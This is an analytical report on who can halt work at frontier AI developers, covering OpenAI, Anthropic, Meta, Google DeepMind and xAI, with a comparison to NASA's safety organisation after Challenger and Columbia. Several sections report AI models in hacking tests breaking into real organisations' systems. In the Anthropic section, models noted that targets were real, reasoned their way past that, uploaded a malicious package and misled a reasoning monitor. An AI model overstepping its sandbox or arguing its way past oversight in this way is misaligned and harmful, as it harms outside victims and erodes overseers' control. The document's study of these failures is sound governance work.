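Whether anyone still looks at all the risks together matters more than the team's name. Constantin's article argued that no single team now did. That would be a loss, because some dangers cut across subjects. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous models, warns that a model able to break out of sandboxes or evade monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. An expert on biological weapons might not think to ask whether a model could tamper with the test. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are now the obvious people to make that connection. It would help to know whether Jain has staff whose job is to look across the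 three subjects.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The group's powers come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before a covered release, the group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

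Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can act without consulting the group, since under the framework the group cannot "filibuster".

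The Safety Advisory Group therefore only advises, and its formal position is fairly weak. Altman is responsible for the company's growth and also decides who advises him on whether a model is safe. Members who expect reappointment have some reason to avoid causing him trouble. The group's one useful protection is OpenAI's promise to document its decisions and reasoning, which means a chief executive who overruled the group would leave evidence for staff and directors to find. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information.

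### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee started out closer to management than it is now, and several of its members made the safety decisions it reviewed. Bajwa and Sriram report that OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board. Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman sat on it, as did employees including Jakub Pachocki, the new chief scientist, and Matt Knight, the head of security.

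That September OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight body of outside directors, without Altman or the employees. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them. In a summary of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

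The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object, and OpenAI made commitments to satisfy them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important ones for safety:

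- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
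- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one other director will serve only on the nonprofit's board.

*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out a matching commitment to have at least two such directors, including the chair.

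There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested the delay of two models. He said its requests for information before a final review had held up releases on many other occasions, and he recalled no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in a review of how the commitments are working. Kolter's account is the best public evidence that anyone other than Altman and his executives has held back an OpenAI model, although it would be more informative if it named the models and explained the delays.

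Not For Private Gain also found several weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that they had their own staff to help them oversee the company. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had appointed two directors since the restructuring, but each sat on both boards.

The committee's clearest power, halting a release, also comes late in a model's life, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the July intrusion. The committee does oversee how the company develops models, so its approval right may extend to internal tests, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI has not published the contract. It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the signs of trouble in May and June. Part-time directors can hardly decide on a Saturday whether to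 stop an evaluation, so their power depends on employees recognising a serious warning and reporting it to them.

### Who paused the work on Astra?

In August 2026, outsiders had a rare chance to see these arrangements in use. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading AI developer to commit to slowing work on one of its models because of concerns about hacking.

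OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the intrusion, the company suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the company had by then confirmed the critical rating, restarted its large training run on 28 August, and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

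Neither post names the person who ordered the pause or mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, as did Altman in a public explanation quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate, so one of them probably made it, but it is unknown whether safety staff asked for the pause or executives imposed it. The difference matters because only a pause requested by safety staff would show that the safety function can get work stopped.

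The episode also shows how much room leadership has to interpret its own rules. For a model with critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI stopped a large part of the work on Astra but let training and tests continue where they met the new requirements. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised these requirements without first updating the framework, which it had said it would do before any model reached that level. OpenAI could reply that it had strong safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating, and it had promised on 18 August to revise the framework. But the requirement to halt is worth less if leadership can decide that a partial halt is enough.

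### The case for merging, and the case against

Chen justifies the July merger by saying that OpenAI now trains models faster and leaves less time between releases, which makes safety work harder to coordinate. Chen told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This aim is sensible, because a safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except approve it or ask for a delay. If the team is there when training starts, it can change what the training rewards or insist on better monitoring, both of which are much less disruptive than a late delay. Woods similarly asks for a safety organisation that is "involved".

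The critics' argument is about what happens when early involvement fails to remove the problem. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* singles out Chen's remark about faster training and shorter release cycles, and stresses that the line from the safety teams now runs through Glaese to Chen. Chen's main job is to produce better models, so a finding that would delay one goes first to people responsible for the schedule, as it did in the first of the three invented companies. (European rules also bear on whether one executive may oversee both research and risk.)

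The Hugging Face intrusion does not settle this argument. The warnings of May, June and early July all came before news of the merger broke on 10 July, a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, so the new reporting line cannot explain why those warnings went unheeded. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, in the same week as the news of the memo. The reorganisation may have distracted people, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The reported break-up of Preparedness came later still.

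OpenAI noticed trouble three times under the earlier arrangement, whatever independence it gave the safety teams, and the tests continued, so the intrusion does not vindicate that arrangement either. But it would be unfair to blame where the safety teams sat, because the warnings of 27 June and 5 July went to incident responders and the security team, and the July memo, as reported, did not move those staff. For an alert like the one in June, OpenAI's new practice of paging the safety, security and research teams together is likely to help more than the merger, and it would work regardless of who managed them.

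The Astra delay is slightly better evidence, because it came after the merger. It shows that a company with safety inside research can still make a considerable sacrifice to slow down. But the intrusion was still fresh in its leaders' minds. A harder test would be whether the company slows down when Jain wants a delay, Chen does not, and there has been no recent incident.

OpenAI could have had most of the benefits of integration without taking this risk. Chen's argument is about where safety staff work and when they join a project, while the critics worry about who controls the safety leader's pay and job, and who hears a disagreement. Safety staff could have worked alongside researchers every day while Kolter's committee had a say in appointing and dismissing their leader, and met that leader regularly without Chen or Altman present. The reported parts of the memo don't mention such an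 arrangement.

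## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and arrangements at other developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive. By contrast, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve certain decisions about dangerous models together with the chief executive. The post comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. The first version of the policy, from 2023, included a commitment to appoint such an officer, and later versions retained it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

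### What the officer decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives reports of breaches. The officer also approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions", a phrase the policy does not define further.

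Approval happens mainly through the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. The report covers all the company's released models, plus any internal model whose risks are significantly greater than those in earlier reports. Specialists inside the company write it, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what should happen to the models.

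Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a smaller role. Anthropic describes the Trust as a separate body that selects board members and advises the company on its public mission.

| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and officer | Both receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism afterwards |
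| Going ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway | Chief executive and officer, with the board and the Trust | Both must approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | The company | The board gives its view; the Trust must approve |
| Ordering an outside review that the policy does not already require | The company or the Trust | The Trust can insist on one |
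| Changing the policy | Chief executive and officer propose | The board approves after consulting the Trust |

Anthropic's directors and trustees usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has more power, since it can halt a release before it happens.

The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Both must approve a plan, so presumably either can block it. The policy also has no rule about who can appoint or dismiss the officer. Anthropic can start using a new model internally between Risk Reports and review that decision in the next report.

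The officer used to have a firmer rule to rely on. GovAI explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The rewritten policy of February 2026 commits the company to a delay in only two situations: when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when all its main competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be right about the industry, but the change weakens the officer's position inside the company, because it is easier to tell a chief executive that the rules require a pause than to argue that a pause is best on balance.

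### Reporting a breach

Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic must tell the board promptly when it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. It also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

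In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Being able to ask informally is useful because people who notice something odd often do not know whether it breaks a rule.

These protections are good, but they cover a limited class of warnings. The engineer in the invented example, who found that a model had logged in to a server outside its sandbox, would have no obvious breach of the policy to report. The policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, and the policy has no procedure for an experiment that goes wrong overnight.

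### Is the officer independent?

The policy does not name the officer. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who stayed on as chief technology officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, the person who approves decisions about risky models also helps lead the research that produces them.

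The officer's role is not independent in the sense used here, because the officer is part of the leadership of the unit under review. In the three lines model, the officer does both first-line and second-line work.

The policy gives no explicit reason for choosing a research leader and does not require the officer to be one. Its section on safety goals suggests a reason, though, as Anthropic observes there that work on reducing risk needs co-operation and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A co-founder is much better placed to demand such sacrifices than a risk manager hired from outside. A chief science officer can also read a Risk Report critically without depending on the research teams to explain it.

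These advantages are real, and OpenAI claimed the same ones for putting safety under a research executive. The drawback is also similar. When a Risk Report is inconvenient for research, the officer has to rule on work he helped plan. The other signature offers limited protection, because it belongs to Dario Amodei, who is also a co-founder and is responsible for the company's commercial success. The Trust cannot easily act as a counterweight either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company through a special share and that, together with employees, they can overrule the Trust.

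The officer seems more like a senior decision-maker with a duty to consider safety than a check on the decision-makers. Anthropic implicitly recognises this problem in its rules on reporting breaches, which provide a way to bypass the officer. It could go further with few drawbacks by letting the board or the Trust appoint and remove the officer, or by requiring a second approval from somebody outside research.

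### Security and incident response

The Responsible Scaling Policy does not give a reporting line for the security function or for incident response. Anthropic's policy page includes an outline of planned safeguards from October 2024, which the company describes as non-binding. The outline lists incident response among the skills of an in-house security team, alongside insider risk and secure design. It also proposes an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee security programmes. If Anthropic followed this plan, its incident responders are part of the security team, and security answers in some way to a committee of executives.

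The evidence about the security function's authority is better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company's security team took charge of a company-wide effort in early April, after concluding that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. This work took precedence over other projects, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

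This is Anthropic's own account, but the power it describes is considerable, and the company used that power three months before it knew of any break-in by its models. Woods's warning that safety organisations are boldest just after a disaster therefore applies less here than to OpenAI's pause on Astra. Anthropic's case also shows that a function can direct other people's work even when outsiders cannot find it on an organisation chart.

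The effort had a gap, however. "What this work missed was evaluations," the company writes, "and third-party evaluations above all."

### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack. One type of test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in commercial products.

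Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models under test broke into real companies' systems. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

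The earliest of these incidents took place in April. Anthropic found them in July, and only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found the first suspicious transcripts that day, and immediately halted all its hacking evaluations. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three victims. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

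In August the company found a fourth case while gathering transcripts for outside reviewers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January, and the first search had missed those runs. Anthropic says in a later, longer assessment that it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

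People at OpenAI saw warnings and continued the work, whereas nobody at Anthropic saw the several warnings in its transcripts. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote at some point that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, and then argued itself out of the idea. Anyone who read those passages would probably have raised the alarm, but for most evaluations Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

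A follow-up letter released by Representative Casar's office says that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is hard to dispute. The letter refers to a delay of roughly three months, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

Once people did know, they halted the tests completely less than a day after finding the first suspicious transcripts. Nobody seems to have argued that the tests should continue while the company investigated. It helped that OpenAI's disclosure had just shown the industry how such an incident could end. One odd transcript in April might not have had the same effect.

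The July and August posts do not identify who ordered the halt or mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust. The officer may well have been closely involved, but Anthropic's most serious known safety failure provides no evidence of how the office works.

The failure also involved two organisations, Anthropic and Irregular, either of which could have checked the connection before the tests. Schuett's worry about risks that each team believes another is managing applies equally to a developer and its contractor. The August post calls the incidents a failure of operational security but also says that the company's internal security was not a contributing factor. Both statements can be true if nobody thought the security team had to protect the contractor's test machines.

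### What Anthropic changed

Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Anthropic also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed.

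The company added a monitor that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, including checking that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. The company announced no change in who reports to whom in its August post.

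The same post describes an earlier episode directly relevant to OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause a run unless they can show that an alert is a false positive. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains models) for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could cheat on, and required a new certificate for each repaired environment before it returned to training. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

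So the weak point in a rule of this kind has already shown up in practice. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers dismissed the flags. They may have been overworked, or the monitors may have been wrong so often that a dismissal was usually correct. It would help to know whether the reviewers answered to people who wanted the environments back in use.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in the later assessment. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let them carry on, and admits that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when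 the evidence was unambiguous.

This affects who should look at an incident. A company that classifies one as a "misconfigured test" will send it to engineers, who will close the connection and may consider the matter finished. Here the alignment researchers kept investigating and found a worse problem. They also found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments. In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

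An outside investigation may eventually supply missing information about the role people played. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR also examined OpenAI's agents. It may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI's reviewers had.

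### Meta's incident

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into another organisation's systems. The model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, altered the victim's internal systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that Irregular, a contractor Anthropic had also used, had misconfigured the test. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox.

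The five questions have only partial answers. Meta has not said who first noticed, when, whom they told or who stopped the test. Irregular, which supplies both companies, knew about the faulty set-up by 27 July, when Anthropic notified it, and may have passed the warning on to Meta. If so, the contractor was a more effective channel than anything inside Meta. But Meta may equally have searched its own records after reading Anthropic's post.

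Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but it does not appear to have done so. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg, released by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), raises the most important question for organisational design, which is how Meta governs the decision to run a model with reduced safeguards. Meta's evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 describes the process that led to the model's release, but approving a release is different from approving a test, and the harm at all three companies came from tests.

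### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. In April 2025 it described an AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's published AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility, chaired it at the time. The company's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework named both councils, and a Google-wide compliance council, as examples of bodies that might approve a response when a model reached a warning level.

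A chief operating officer has some distance from research, so this arrangement may be slightly more independent than Anthropic's. But a list of examples does not give any particular body the authority to decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers twice a year, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the company's executives agreeing. The index recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audits. There is no further public information, and no disclosed incident comparable to those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that would show how the councils work in practice.

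At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, there is an incident to examine but hardly any structure to compare. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for the company's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed before the company said anything. The next day xAI announced that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its existing review of such changes. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers at all hours.

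These repairs were sensible. The middle one is the most instructive because a reviewer at xAI already had the right to approve changes, but the software let an employee proceed without approval. The company did not disclose who the employee was or whom the new monitoring team would report to. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours. Either the round-the-clock monitoring team was not yet working properly or it could not act fast enough.

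The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that no procedure linked the company's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. Without such a procedure, crossing a threshold does not require anyone to halt a release.

### How outsiders score these arrangements

Two projects have tried to compare developers systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and G42. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780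 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 20% for governance, which covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median was 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail. Seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit.

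A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, which exceeds the median by more than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have already worked out how to govern themselves, whereas some methods of analysing AI risks do not exist yet. If so, developers have less excuse for low scores on governance than on the other parts of the study.

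The *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with grades set by seven outside experts. For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments to pause. It considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thinks the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

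The institute campaigns on these issues. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026, as Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself. The institute's panel still ranked Anthropic first, so hostility to the company does not seem to have driven the grades.

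Neither project observes how companies make decisions. Stelling and colleagues score only published frameworks, and they give credit for having a commitment without judging its quality or checking whether the company keeps it. They also scored Anthropic before it rewrote its policy. The index draws on a wider range of material, including companies' records on incidents and whistleblowing, and five developers answered its survey, though xAI did not. But its evidence on who can stop a release still comes from what companies publish or choose to disclose.

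A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a framework names nobody who can halt a release, an outsider can see that from the document alone, and staff with a warning may not know where to take it. A high score shows only that the company has written something down. By the time evidence collection for the index ended on 3 June 2026, at least two of Anthropic's four break-ins had happened without anyone at the company knowing.

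## NASA's safety organisation after Challenger and Columbia

A published policy can show who may stop work, but outsiders usually learn whether anyone will use that authority only after an accident. NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. It reorganised its safety staff that summer, then lost Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. Investigators examined NASA after both accidents, so readers can compare their findings to see what moving a safety office changed and what it didn't.

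### The "silent" safety programme

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, had been discussing problems with the joints for years. The night before the launch, the engineers told Marshall officials that the cold weather could freeze the O-rings and cause a disaster, but company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

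Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to NASA's call with Thiokol, and none belonged to the team that made the main decisions during the countdown. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". It had realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

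NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but he had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Most safety staff worked at NASA's field centres, often under the people they checked. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the people who supervised the shuttles' preparation for launch.

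These offices had the figures to spot a rise in O-ring problems but missed it. On the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found only one problem with an O-ring in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had at least one. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, told the Rogers Commission that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." Marshall had also placed a formal constraint on six launches because of O-ring damage, but did not tell the shuttle programme's managers, although the rules required it to.

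The safety staff's weak position on the organisation chart explains only part of the failure. In 1983 the head of safety at Johnson Space Center, where the programme's managers worked, proposed a change that greatly reduced the number of problems Marshall had to report to them. He later said he was trying to streamline the system. After the change, none of Marshall's monthly problem lists from 1984 and 1985 went to the programme's managers. A safety director with more seniority and his own budget could have made the same mistake.

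### The office NASA created in 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, who runs the agency. The office would have direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, enough staff to do the job, and independence from the programmes it checked. The administrator, James Fletcher, created a safety office at NASA headquarters in July 1986.

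The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that NASA had carried out only part of the recommendation. The new office set policy, but its head had no direct authority over safety staff at the field centres, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 1999 a review team found that safety staff were still not independent enough. Three years later a task force found that safety staff had no authority to halt a critical part of a mission, and suggested giving them one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

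Columbia is therefore only a limited test of independent safety functions, because NASA had not set up a fully independent one. It had given one official access to the top of the agency and left budgets and decision rights mostly where they were. At Kennedy, safety staff even became less independent. By 2003 the centre had assigned them to the directorate that prepared the shuttles, which was very close to the arrangement that the Rogers Commission had criticised.

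### Three requests for a photograph

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. But the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit, and engineers and managers asked for its help through three channels.

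| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What that person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, chair of the group reviewing the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy | Called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, on behalf of worried employees | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Phoned a military office to ask what a request would involve |
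| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate | Told Rocha the next day that the programme was not asking for pictures |

None of these requests followed the official route, which ran through the engineers supporting the flight, then the Mission Management Team, then an officer in mission control. Rocha's team sent its request through his own department instead, largely because no mission manager was taking part in the team's work. As a result, the programme's managers saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

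Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team and had the authority to approve the pictures. On 22 January, after Austin told her about the calls to the military, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the team assessing the damage. NASA's liaison officer then cancelled the request, less than 90 minutes after Hale had made it.

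Ham gave more than one reason. She told colleagues that nobody had an official requirement for images and that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. She was also concerned that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt the crew's experiments. But her role in preparing the next shuttle launch may also have affected her judgement, because NASA's rules would have required a delay if foam turned out to be a serious danger. Most of her questions about the foam that week concerned that launch.

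Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although Ham had mainly been responding to the calls by Hale and Austin. A contractor's manager had told the team that it would get pictures only if it could show a "mandatory need". That meant proving that the damage was serious, which the engineers needed the pictures to find out. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

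Safety staff also had opportunities to intervene. Michael Card, of the headquarters safety office, discussed a possible request with a safety manager at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety. The manager had heard that the strike was within NASA's past experience, and O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. O'Connor already knew about the foam. He had asked for an assessment of the hazard during a review before the previous flight, according to an email that Shack sent during the mission.

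On 29 January Card told William Readdy, who was in charge of space flight at headquarters, that the military was offering to take pictures of Columbia. Readdy accepted, but only if this did not interfere with other work, and nobody took any pictures. Three days later Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

Pictures of the damage might have saved Columbia's crew. NASA later concluded, in a study for the investigators, that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had established within about a week that the damage was catastrophic.

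### Independent on paper

O'Connor did not work for the shuttle programme, and many of the safety staff at the centres formally did not either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says they stayed silent mainly because they depended on the programme for money and information.

The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from each centre, so it supported the livelihoods of the experts who were supposed to challenge it. Roles also overlapped. One division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at important points in launch preparations. He organised a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

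The safety staff's lack of information was at least as serious. They could not do their own detailed analyses, so in meetings they had to accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always knew more. The analyst in the second invented company, who could not see the research division's logs, was in a similar position.

The assessment of Columbia's wing shows why this mattered. Boeing's engineers in Houston used a program called Crater, which its developers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage from small pieces. Boeing had recently moved this work from California, and NASA had predicted that the move would increase risk. Nobody in Houston consulted the more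 experienced team in California. A safety representative who worked on the analysis agreed with it. A safety office with its own specialists might have noticed how far the foam exceeded Crater's tested range, and would have had someone to send to the meeting.

Reporting lines were only part of the problem, because NASA was also short of money. John Logsdon, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told PBS that the shuttle programme lost 40% of its budget and 40% of its workforce during the 1990s. Even with better reporting lines, safety staff would have had fewer colleagues and less time.

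### What the Columbia board recommended

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered asking NASA only for better policies and procedures, but decided that a change of structure had the best chance of working. It recommended a technical authority: a group of engineers, separate from the shuttle programme, with the final say on technical standards. This group would

- set the standards and be the only body able to waive them;
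- decide what counted as an anomaly;
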